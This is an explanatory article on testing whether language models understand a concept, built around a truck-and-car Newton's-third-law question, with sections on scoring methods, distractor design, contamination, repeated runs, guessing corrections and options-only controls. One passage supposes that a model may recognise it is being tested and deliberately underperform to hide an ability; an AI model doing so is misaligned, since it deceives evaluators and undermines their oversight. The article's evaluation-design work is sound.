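# Testing whether a language model understands a concept by changing the answers and the question

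## What a test of understanding has to show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first train the program to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models.

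Researchers often test what a language model knows with multiple-choice exams, which are easy to run, can be marked by a computer, and give scores that anyone can compare. But a score shows only how often the model picked the correct option, which it can do without understanding the concept behind the question. Teachers have the same problem with students and deal with it by asking the question in another form. Researchers likewise change the wrong answers, remove the right one, reword the question, or alter a detail so that a different answer becomes correct.

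### The truck and the car

Here is a question from introductory mechanics.

A 3,000 kg truck collides with a 1,000 kg car. Which experiences the larger force?

- (A) the truck
- (B) the car
- (C) both the same
- (D) it depends on which was faster

The answer is C. Under Newton's third law, two interacting objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other, whatever their masses or speeds. But acceleration is force divided by mass, so the same force gives the car three times the acceleration of the truck, and the people in the car fare worse.

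The third law is a concept, meaning a rule that applies to many cases, rather than a single fact such as the boiling point of ethanol. The correct option of a multiple-choice question is its key, and the wrong options are its distractors. A good distractor is the answer people would choose if they held a particular misconception, which is a specific mistaken belief that many people share. Option B attracts people who think the heavier body pushes harder. *Student Behavior and Epistemological Framing* (2007) includes a physics worksheet with the typical reasoning that the car reacts more in the crash, so the bigger force must act on it. Option D attracts people who think the faster or more active body pushes harder.

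When a question asks about the forces between a truck and a car it hits, the answer that the truck exerts the greater force is a strong distractor, a wrong option that many students choose. Maries and Singh (2013), in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*, collected answers to such a question from about 900 students at the University of Pittsburgh. It came from the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question test of Newtonian mechanics from 1992. Before the course, 73% of the students chose this answer, and 39% still chose it afterwards. About 1% chose any of the other wrong options.

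### How a model gives its answer

A tester can get a language model's answer without having it write anything. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes lettered scoring, in which the tester lists the options after the question, adds "Answer:", and checks which letter the model gives the highest probability as the next token. In cloze scoring, the tester adds each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities the model gives to the words of each option, such as "the truck", "the car" or "both the same", so the options never appear together in the model's input.

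Cloze scoring has a complication. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to score low merely because they are long. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), which covers a set of healthcare exam questions, corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

P(option) = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)^(1/m)

where q₁ to qₘ are the probabilities of the option's m tokens. Suppose one option has four tokens at 0.5 each and another has two tokens at 0.4 each. The plain products are 0.06 and 0.16, so the second option wins. The geometric means are 0.5 and 0.4, and the first wins. The same model, with the same probabilities, has "chosen" two different answers. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares a range of such methods and has its main finding in its title.

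The tester can instead let the model write out an answer, which is also how people use chatbots. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, had three models describe the picture that came with each physics question, derive the physics step by step, and only then give a letter. This gives the tester reasons to inspect along with the letter. Tufino and colleagues classify these reasons only as text the model produced and make no claim about the processes inside it. A model's written answer can also differ from the letter it gives the highest probability. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), which dealt mostly with small open models, points out that one of the four letters always ranks highest, even when all four together have a tiny probability and the model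 was about to write something else.

### Three ways to be right

Suppose that a model answers C. It may have grasped the third law and applied it to the collision.

The model may also have recalled the answer. Truck-and-car collisions are a staple of physics teaching, and the Force Concept Inventory has circulated for decades, with its answer keys online. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "memorization" for near-exact retrieval, which succeeds only while the wording stays almost the same. It separates this from the looser familiarity that comes from thousands of similar problems. Its example is mathematics exercises, where the fourth of some type may require thought but the ten-thousand-and-first is closer to muscle memory. A model with that kind of familiarity might never have seen this question and still habitually answer "the same" whenever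 two vehicles collide.

The options may also have given the answer away. This happened with neural networks tested on visual puzzles, though these were not language models. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) describes RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles in the style of an IQ test. The program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its colour or size, so the right option had the most common value for every attribute. Networks that saw only the options, without the puzzle, scored above 90%. The truck question also contains cues. A and B mirror each other, D is noncommittal, and anyone who has taken a few physics tests will suspect that the unexciting "both the same" was included because it is true.

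People can even reach the correct answer through errors that cancel out. *Applying a resources framework* (2007) examines student answers to a series of questions about car-and-truck collisions. Many students correctly chose equal forces when a light, fast car hit a heavy, slower truck, but answered incorrectly when the two vehicles had the same speed or the truck stood still. A student who believes that both weight and speed add force could think the two effects cancel and answer "equal" without using Newton's third law.

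### Why one correct answer shows little

Adding more questions from the same published test can rule out guessing, but not recall. Suppose that a model that understands the law always picks C, the correct answer, that a model that has memorised the question also always picks C, and that a guessing model picks it one time in four. A single correct answer then favours understanding over guessing by four to one, but doesn't help separate understanding from recall. Five correct answers to five questions from the test raise the ratio for understanding over guessing to 1,024 to one (4⁵), while the ratio for understanding over recall stays at one to one.

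One question is also a poor test of a concept. The Force Concept Inventory has four questions on Newton's third law. After the course, the share of Pittsburgh students who answered wrong ranged from 27% on the question about a car pushing a truck at constant speed to 56% on the one about the same car and truck speeding up. The law applies in the same way to both. A tester who asked only one of these questions would have judged the class very differently depending on which one it was.

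Early tests of chatbots show the same unevenness. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) reports that on the Force Concept Inventory, ChatGPT-3.5 performed about as well as a first-semester physics student and ChatGPT-4 came close to an expert. But *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills* (2024) prints a conversation in which ChatGPT-3.5 failed to apply Newton's third law to a car pushing a truck with a dead engine. After the user challenged it, ChatGPT-3.5 restated the law correctly, then concluded that the car's push might be greater than the truck's because the truck's engine was off.

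ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date. In December 2025 and January 2026, Tufino and colleagues tested newer models, which have since been superseded too, on 21 questions about relative motion. Neither the questions nor the answers had ever appeared online. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%. A group of 267 first-year physics students averaged 62%. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, and scored 85–86% with it on. The models can't have earned these scores by recalling the questions, but the physics is standard, and recalling similar problems may well have helped.

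Some odd failures don't show up in the averages. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 never solved a question that 84% of the students got right, because it misread the drawing. On another question, it chose a wrong answer in 97% of its attempts when the English text contained the word "comoving", but was right 80% of the time after the researchers replaced that word with "attached". A single wrong answer therefore also shows little about understanding, since the model may have misread a picture or a word rather than misunderstood the physics.

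### A working definition

A test therefore has to check whether a model succeeds across cases that share the concept and differ in everything else. All the tests described below use that success as their working definition of understanding. For the third law, the cases have to differ in the vehicles, their masses and speeds, the wording, the order of the options and the distractors. The correct answer has to vary too, because a model that replies "the same" to every question about a collision would pass any set of questions on which "the same" is always correct.

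The definition is close to the one Odouard and Mitchell adopt, on which understanding a concept requires the ability to use it in varied contexts. They applied it to two programs with high scores on RAVEN. Both had solved ordinary puzzles that involved sameness (some attribute stays constant along a row) and progression, but did worse on new puzzles that the researchers had built by hand around these ideas. One program solved 89% of the ordinary test puzzles, 62% of the new sameness puzzles and 68% of the new progression puzzles. The other solved 73%, 49% and 44%.

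Philosophers of science have reached a similar view. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats scientific understanding as the ability to use an explanation, and proposes to test it by asking what would happen if things had been different. For example, someone who can use the third law can say what would happen if the truck were parked, or if it weighed the same as the car.

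No finite test can vary everything, so a model that passes has shown understanding only to some degree and over some range of cases. For example, a model may apply Newton's third law correctly to collisions but fail to apply it to a tug-of-war.

### Whether success is understanding or a sign of it

Some philosophers would say that a test needs to show nothing beyond competence. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is practical mastery, so a student of mathematics should practise the moves until they come rather than wait for a feeling of insight. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in people and in AI. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) presents both positions and rejects them, arguing that competence is a fact about behaviour while understanding is a fact about how a mind is organised. Two people can have the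 same exam record even though only one of them grasps how the subject fits together, and that person is more reliable on unfamiliar cases. On this account, we talk about understanding because we see only a small part of anyone's behaviour and need a basis for predicting the rest.

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, also argues that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient. The standard illustration is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. It would pass any test of behaviour, but few people would say that it understood anything.

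Block's table is a good argument against treating success and understanding as the same thing, but a weaker argument about actual models, because no system can store a reply to every possible question. A system that keeps succeeding on questions written after its training must be using a more compact method than looking up replies. It could still be relying on a collection of narrow shortcuts, which would pass any test that only included questions those shortcuts can handle.

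The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a more radical objection in 1990. He argued that a system that defines symbols only through other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. If he is right, a model that has processed only text could answer every version of the truck question without connecting the word "force" to any push or crash. No written test can address this objection, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over it.

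In a second paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't avoid the question of understanding by reporting only scores. Suppose a doctor consults a model about an unusual patient. The model has scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but a model that relies on shortcuts could have scored the same, and the doctor needs to know whether the success will extend to this patient. To find out, she has to separate answers that depend on the structure of the disease from answers that depend on surface features of the description, which is the old distinction between understanding and parroting.

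The same paper warns that a short exam may reveal less about a language model than about a person, since people who can explain something can usually also apply it. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, so a good answer may come from a poor mechanism, or other mechanisms may outweigh a sound one and produce a wrong answer.

Brandom and his critics still need the same evidence, which is success across varied cases. Brandom considers that success to be understanding, while his critics consider it a sign of understanding that an examination of the model's internals might overrule. The working definition treats the success as what a test can measure and leaves open what produces it.

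Each test below changes the base question, here the one about the truck and the car, so that a model that understands the law should still answer correctly, while a model that reached C some other way should get it wrong.

| Test | With the truck and the car | Explanation it is meant to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Change the wrong answers | Replace A, B and D with other distractors | The model found C by comparing the options |
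| Remove the correct answer | Replace C with "None of the other answers" | The model picked the option that looked most familiar |
| Ask why someone would choose a wrong answer | Ask what belief leads people to B | The model knows which option is right but not what is wrong with the others |
| Reword the question, same answer | Describe the crash in other words | The model recalled the wording |
| Reword the question, new answer | Ask which vehicle has the larger acceleration, so that B is correct | The model answers "the same" to any collision |
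| Ask the model to make the edit | Ask for a small change that makes B correct | The model reacts to a change without knowing which details matter |
| Compare definition and use | Ask for the third law, then for its application | The model recites a definition it cannot apply |

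## Writing the questions, fixing the conditions and scoring the answers

All seven tests start from a base question, so a fault in that question carries over into every variant. Science teachers have decades of practice writing such questions for concept inventories, which test whether students grasp the main ideas of a subject. The Force Concept Inventory is the most widely used. In *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories*, Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2014) count more than 60 others in physics and astronomy and describe how researchers build them. Most of the procedure works equally well for language models.

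### From misconceptions to distractors

The tester chooses a concept and lists the mistaken beliefs that people hold about it. For Newton's third law, these include that the heavier body pushes harder, that the faster body pushes harder, and that a body standing still only gets in the way and exerts no force. The tester writes a separate distractor for each belief, so that if a model keeps picking one, the tester knows which belief its answers match.

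The list should come from people who hold the beliefs. Madsen and colleagues describe how researchers interview students or give them open-ended questions, look for patterns in the wrong answers, and write the distractors in the students' own words. *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches* proposes a shortcut. A program groups written answers that share an error, and subject specialists turn each group's key words or summary into a distractor.

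Specialists who skip this step and rely on their own judgement often guess wrong. In *Exploring pedagogical content knowledge of physics teaching assistants* (2026), teaching assistants predicted students' most common wrong answers to two questions about energy and momentum, and scored 43% and 52%. One question concerned two pucks in an elastic collision, which leaves their total kinetic energy unchanged. A third of the students knew that the pucks' total momentum stays constant, but thought that the kinetic energy of one puck alone does too. Some assistants expected students to make the cruder mistake of considering only energy and forgetting momentum. *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2019) reports that its team decided against having experts rate distractors because experts are poor judges of which ones attract people.

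Two or three good distractors usually come easily, and the fourth is the main difficulty, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020). Adding a filler option does harm. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* points out that students ignore distractors that match nothing they believe and may reach the correct answer by elimination. A tester who has found only two real misconceptions should offer three options and adjust the score for the higher chance of guessing correctly.

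Language models can also write distractors. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained a version of Llama to do this and replaced the wrong options in MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. They tested 21 open models on both versions. Accuracy was about 5 points lower on average with the new distractors, but the models' ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order). Such distractors are good enough for ranking models but less useful for diagnosing a misunderstanding, since nobody has shown that each one matches a belief people hold. When the key was "all of these", the trained Llama also sometimes wrote false options, which made the key wrong.

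### Checking every variant

One base question per concept isn't enough, because twice as many Pittsburgh students gave wrong answers to some questions on the third law as to others. The tester should draft several in different settings, such as two skaters pushing apart, a hammer striking a nail and a horse pulling a cart. Three base questions with four variants each make twelve questions for one concept, and someone who knows the subject has to check all twelve.

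*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) lists published exam questions with wrong answer keys, several correct options, ambiguous wording or missing context. For some commonsense questions, people rated a distractor as the most plausible answer more than 20% of the time. Balepur and colleagues recommend the checklists that educators have long used, which include the rule that a question must have exactly one correct option.

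A small edit can easily break that rule. Suppose the tester rewords "Which experiences the larger force?" as "Which is hit harder?" In everyday English the car is hit harder, because it is thrown back more violently. Option B is now defensible, and a model that chooses it may still understand the third law. One safeguard is to have two people answer each variant without seeing the key, and to rewrite any variant where their answers differ from each other or from the key.

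Builders of concept inventories also interview students to check that those who choose the correct answer do so for the right reasons. *Developing an Action Concept Inventory* (2016), which describes a test on a principle of theoretical physics, reports 31 interviews in which students thought aloud, 20 more to validate the questions, and a review of the resulting test by four experts. Few people who test language models have the resources for this. They can borrow an established inventory instead, but the best-checked questions tend to have circulated longest, so models may have seen them in training.

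### What a human comparison group adds

Without a human comparison group, a tester can't tell whether reworded questions are harder for everyone or only for the model. Suppose a model scores 90% on the base questions and 75% on the reworded versions. If physics students also lose 15 points, the new wording is probably harder or less clear for everyone. If the students' scores don't change, the problem is with the model.

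Which people should try the questions depends on the purpose. Subject experts can show that a question has a clear answer, while beginners can show that the distractors attract people who misunderstand the concept. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because its aim is to compare AI systems with people in general. For a test of Newton's third law, students who have taken a mechanics course are a more useful comparison.

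Burnell and colleagues also ask that people and the model work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, how much time they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

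Small differences in wording can affect a model's answers. Tufino and colleagues gave their models an English translation of an Italian inventory. The word "comoving", which misled GPT-5.2, has associations with Einstein's relativity that the Italian phrase *solidale al corpo* lacks. Since 87% of the students answered that question correctly, anyone who compared only the scores would have attributed the model's error to a poor grasp of physics rather than to the translation.

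A comparison group also shows whether people and models make the same mistakes. The students and all three models did badly on a question about a liquid on a slope with friction. The students' wrong answers were spread over several distractors, while the models mostly chose one.

### New, private and public questions

A model may have seen a public question and its answer during training, which researchers call contamination. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a collection of English reading exams. The developers of most current models don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model has seen a question.

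Physics teachers have tried to keep their inventories away from students for the same reason. PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, gives them only to verified educators, and Madsen and colleagues advise against handing out questions or answers after the test. The older inventories have still ended up on the internet.

The safest questions are those the tester writes after the model's training data ends and keeps offline until the test. Questions written earlier can also work if they have never appeared online, like the inventory that Tufino and colleagues used. But if questions stay private for good, other researchers can't inspect them for errors, so Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the private questions and the results. Balepur and colleagues favour exams that keep adding fresh questions, and suggest working with trivia writers and testing organisations,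 who produce new ones anyway. A question may stop being private once a tester sends it to a company's model, unless the company agrees not to keep it or train on it.

Public questions are still useful because comparing a model's scores on a public and a private exam of similar difficulty can show how much recall contributes. This comparison is especially useful when the tester makes the same change to both exams, as researchers have done by removing the correct answers.

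### Settings, fresh conversations and repeated runs

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working at length before they answer, and turning it on can reverse a test's result. On a question about a liquid on a frictionless slope, GPT-5.2 was right in 7% of attempts with reasoning off and 90% with it set to "high". A tester who ran the question only with reasoning off would have reported that GPT-5.2 couldn't do this physics.

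Tufino and colleagues left reasoning off in their main test because they wanted all three models to run at the same temperature, and OpenAI's interface would not accept a temperature while reasoning was on. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into selecting each token. Matching this setting put one model at a disadvantage. It is better to test with reasoning both on and off and report both results, as they did. Testing with reasoning on shows more of what the model can do, while the results with it off may matter to people who use the model that way.

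Each variant should go to the model in a fresh conversation. If the model sees a reworded copy of the truck question just after answering the original, it can repeat its earlier answer or infer why the wording changed, and either would spoil the comparison. Tufino and colleagues sent every question separately and carried nothing over from one attempt to the next.

A model may answer the same question differently each time because its output is partly random. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off was given each of the 21 questions 30 times, and it answered 10 of them correctly every time. It answered a question about a pendulum in free fall correctly in 60% of attempts, so whether it passed or failed on a single run would have been almost a matter of luck. Even with 30 attempts, that 60% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

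A test needs enough questions, even if the model attempts each one many times. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on the 21 questions, but its accuracy varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 37 points. If the 21 questions are treated as a sample of all the questions one could ask on the topic, the average has a standard error of 8 points (37/√21). Writing more questions would reduce this error, but running each existing question 1,000 times would hardly reduce it.

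A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Four lettered options look like an exam, and the truck question resembles one that physics teachers have set for decades. The model may then suspect a trick or choose the sort of answer that examiners like. It could also answer badly on purpose if it had some reason to hide an ability. Physics teachers face a milder form of this problem, and some call the Force Concept Inventory a "mechanics survey" so that students won't look it up. A tester can put the same problem into an ordinary request, such as one from someone writing a road-safety leaflet, and see whether the answer changes. The tester can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although finding none doesn't show that the model didn't recognise the test.

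### How academic studies fall short

Many published studies don't report these conditions, and many use models that are already out of date. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a DeepSeek model to read the papers and two human coders to check a sample of its work.

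They measured how far the best model in each paper trailed the best model available at the time of the test. For this they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap grew by about 4 points a year.

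The gap is real, but the median of 10.45 points is a rough estimate because it depends heavily on when the models are assumed to have been tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be read gave a test date, and the estimate assumes that the rest tested their models 180 days before publication. If the assumed delay is zero, the median gap rises to 14.84 points, and if it is a year, the gap falls to 3.83. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, but these papers may come from more careful researchers, so the true figure for the whole literature could well be higher.

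Missing details make the audit's own model counts uncertain. It lists GPT-3.5 or an older model as the main model in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 and 185 of 3,868 from 2026. Only 174 of the 810 and 33 of the 185 name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others refer only to "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5. Of the papers that test a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% report in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% do so in the abstract. About half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

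None of this shows that the findings are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study with a newer model, and a finding that GPT-4 failed a test remains true of GPT-4. But readers can often learn little from such a finding about what current models can do. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that each paper could add two sentences giving the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and the level of capability the paper makes claims about. Papers that test understanding should also give the date, the prompt and the number of runs.

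### Correcting for guessing

Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among M options on the rest. Its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/M. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

After correcting for guessing, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. With four options, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. The same accuracy becomes 0.40 with two options and 0.67 with ten. The correction therefore matters most when a variant has more or fewer options than its base question.

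The formula assumes, often wrongly, that a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the options. A model that can always rule out two of four options and then guesses will score 50%, or 0.33 after the correction, without knowing any of the answers. An options-only control, in which the model sees the options but not the question, gives a better measure of how much cues in the options help. Good distractors lower the score instead. Madsen and colleagues note that students often score well below chance on concept inventories because the wrong answers express what they believe. A negative score can therefore be a sign that the distractors are working.

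### Telling slips from gaps

Accuracy also does not distinguish a model that makes occasional slips from one that lacks some concepts altogether. The group score, which is the share of concepts for which the model gets every variant right, can separate them. Suppose each concept has four variants and two models both have an accuracy of 90%. The first knows every concept but slips at random on 10% of its answers, so it gets all four variants right for 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of concepts. The second makes no slips but wholly lacks 10% of the concepts, so its group score is 90%.

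Real models probably lack some concepts and also make occasional mistakes about concepts they have. An accuracy of 90% with a group score of 80% would fit a model that lacks about 6% of the concepts and gets about 4% of its answers about the others wrong.

But a low group score can have another cause. A model might answer "the same" to every collision question and use similar shortcuts elsewhere, so that for 40% of concepts it fails the one variant whose answer is different.

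| Model | Accuracy | Group score with four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Slips at random on 10% of answers | 90% | 66% |
| Wholly lacks 10% of the concepts | 90% | 90% |
| Fails one particular variant for 40% of concepts | 90% | 60% |

The models in the top and bottom rows look similar, although one understands the concepts and the other doesn't. Repeated runs distinguish them, because random slips affect different variants from run to run, while a shortcut fails on the same ones. The number of variants also has to appear beside the score, because the score of the model that slips at random would fall from 66% to 43% with eight variants instead of four.

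### Testing whether a drop is real

Suppose a tester changes 200 questions and the model's accuracy falls. To find out whether chance could explain the fall, the tester compares the model's answer to each original question with its answer to the changed version. If 24 answers go from right to wrong and 6 go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points.

The other 170 questions came out the same both times and say nothing about the direction of the effect. If the change made no difference, the 30 that flipped should have split about evenly, 15 each way. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, measures how far the split departs from that:

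(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324/30 = 10.8

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 10.8 about once in a thousand. Pairing the questions makes the test much more sensitive. If the model had 160 right before the change and 142 after, treating these as results on two unrelated sets of questions would give a value of only about 4.4.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction, not only on the size of the drop. If 48 questions had gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the drop would still be 9 points, but the statistic would be 324/78 = 4.2, which is far weaker evidence. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. A model's answers to four variants of one concept tend to be right or wrong together, so 200 questions on 50 concepts provide less evidence than 200 questions on 200 concepts. In that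 case, the tester should compare scores concept by concept.

Testers often save effort by changing only the questions that the model got right the first time. This biases the test against the model, because no question can go from wrong to right and every random error is counted as an effect of the change. A model that makes random errors on 10% of its answers would seem to lose 10 points even if the tester changed nothing. Testers can avoid this by keeping the questions that the model got wrong, and by running the unchanged questions a second time to see how many answers change by chance.

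## Changing the wrong answers

"Both the same" is the correct answer to the truck question regardless of the other options, so a tester can move, replace or add wrong answers and see whether the model's accuracy falls.

### Shuffling the options

The simplest change reorders the same four options to test whether the model prefers a particular letter. A model that tends to pick C will get the truck question right whenever "both the same" is option C, and a tester who uses only one order can't tell that habit from knowledge.

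Four orders are enough to cancel out a preference for particular letters. The tester puts the key at A, B, C and D in turn, keeps the distractors in the same relative order, and rewrites any option that refers to another by its letter, such as "both A and B". If a model ignores what the options say and picks each letter at a fixed rate, its accuracy with the key at A is the rate at which it picks A, and likewise for the other letters. Those rates add up to 1, so its mean accuracy over the four orders is 0.25 however strongly it favours one letter. A mean above 0.25 therefore has to come from the content of the options.

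*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) applied this method to 400 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, showing the models only the answer options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%, so it was right 65% of the time when the correct answer was D and 12% when it was A. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% regardless of the correct answer's position. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27%, which is within the margin of error of random guessing.

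A model's letter preference is probably weaker when it can see the question, but the preference can still produce a false drop in accuracy if the key moves when the distractors are changed. The tester should leave the key where it was or average the results over all four positions.

### Hiding the question

Ovcharov used an options-only control, in which the tester leaves out the question and asks the model which option is most likely to be correct.

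Ukraine's commission for selecting judges published the full exam in 2024, with 11,990 four-option questions and their official answers. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The official answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer is "perform various everyday transactions". The Civil Code uses the first phrase, so someone who knows the code could choose it without seeing the question.

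In August 2026, Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders. It picked the correct answer 38% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, whereas guessing would do that on fewer than one question. A program that searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so the correct answer was seldom recognisable as a quotation.

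Ovcharov tried to fix this by removing every question that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight without seeing the question. This left 8,128 questions, but filtering against Haiku did not make the exam safe to use with stronger models. Without the question, Haiku scored 20% on the remaining set, which is below chance, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 32% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. A revision of the paper adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 49%.

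Letter preferences complicate these scores too. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% on the filtered questions, apparently better than chance, but it picked A 92% of the time and A was the key for 29% of them. The score that a model would earn from its habit alone is

habit score = Σ (share of the model's picks at a letter × share of keys at that letter)

For Llama this gives 0.92 × 0.290 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.29, which accounts for nearly all of its score. GPT-5.6 scores 26.5 points above what its habit alone would give, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Sonnet 4.6 about 8. The other 14 models that took no part in the filtering all score within about 3 points of what their habits alone would give.

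Those 14 may look better than they are, because the filter kept the questions on which Haiku's favourite option was wrong, and a model with similar preferences will make the same mistakes. On a sample of the questions the filter removed, 11 of the 12 other models in the August test scored between 52% and 79% without seeing the question.

The exam had been online for two years, so the strongest models may have seen it during training. Ovcharov checked by hiding one distractor and asking for its exact wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But in the options-only control, they did no better on the questions whose distractors they could reproduce than on the others. Recall therefore probably doesn't explain most of their success, though no equally strong model with older training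 data was available for comparison.

How well a model can answer without the question depends more on the format of the options than on the subject. LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, has 1,655 four-option questions whose options only point to statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 23% on these when given only the options.

Ovcharov did not test people. A Ukrainian lawyer might also do well without seeing the questions, and if so, the problem would be how examiners write the options, not anything specific to language models.

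### Whether a model that can guess does guess

A model that can pick the correct answer from the options alone may still use the question when it can read it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". The first question asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, and the second asks what increases moisture. A model that used only the options would give the same answer to both and get exactly one right.

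Balepur and Rudinger searched six collections of commonsense questions for such pairs, in which the correct answer to each question closely resembled a wrong answer to the other. They found 820 questions and tested 12 open models of the time, from families such as Llama 2 and Mistral. Most of the models did better than chance when shown only the options. When the models also saw the questions, their ranking on the paired set was nearly the same as on the original collections, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. No model fell sharply in the ranking, and Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none owed its position to cues in the options.

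That conclusion is about the models' ranking and provides little information about their scores. If cues had raised every model's score by the same amount, removing them would not have changed the ranking. Scores on the original and paired questions are hard to compare because the paired questions have two options and the originals had up to eight.

The objection still holds. In Ovcharov's results, GPT-5.6 scored 96% on 400 filtered questions when it saw the question and 52% when it saw only the options, so it needed the question for at least 43% of them. For the rest, it may have used the question, the options or both. Even a correct answer from the options alone may draw on real knowledge, as with the phrase from the Civil Code.

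### Replacing weak distractors

If the options-only control shows that a distractor is too easy to dismiss, the tester can write a better one. In the truck question, the tester could replace "neither experiences a force", which would attract almost nobody, with "the one that was moving", which matches a belief that students hold. The replacement should resemble the other options in length and style. "The truck, because it is heavier" would stand out beside three options of two or three words.

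It is easy to overcorrect when replacing distractors. Ovcharov replaced those in 197 questions with the correct answers to other questions from the same branch of law. Given only the options, Sonnet 4.6 fell from 39% to 17% accuracy, well below chance, because the replacements were similar enough to one another to make the key the odd one out. Ovcharov considers the new set as exploitable as the old one because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks best, but guessing among the other three would succeed only about 28% of the time. A more serious problem is that the new options steer a model away from the key for reasons unrelated to the law. With the question included, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, and some of that drop may not reflect what it knows.

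The model under test shouldn't write its own distractors. On 113 questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 38% in the options-only control with distractors it had written and 27% with the original human-written ones. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but using another company's model to write them removes the risk and has no drawback.

A more tempting distractor may also be arguably correct, as "the car" is when the question asks which vehicle is hit harder. If the model's score drops, the tester should recheck that the new distractor it chose is wrong before attributing the drop to the model.

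### Adding options and pooling answers

Adding options makes guessing harder. MMLU-Pro, a tougher successor to MMLU, has ten options instead of four, which cuts the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%. But few concepts have nine common misconceptions to use as the wrong answers.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, give the model more options per question without writing new ones. They take several questions about the same text or topic, put all their options into one shuffled list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Each option can be used only once. A wrong answer to one question may be the right answer to another, so the model can no longer succeed by dismissing a few options that look wrong.

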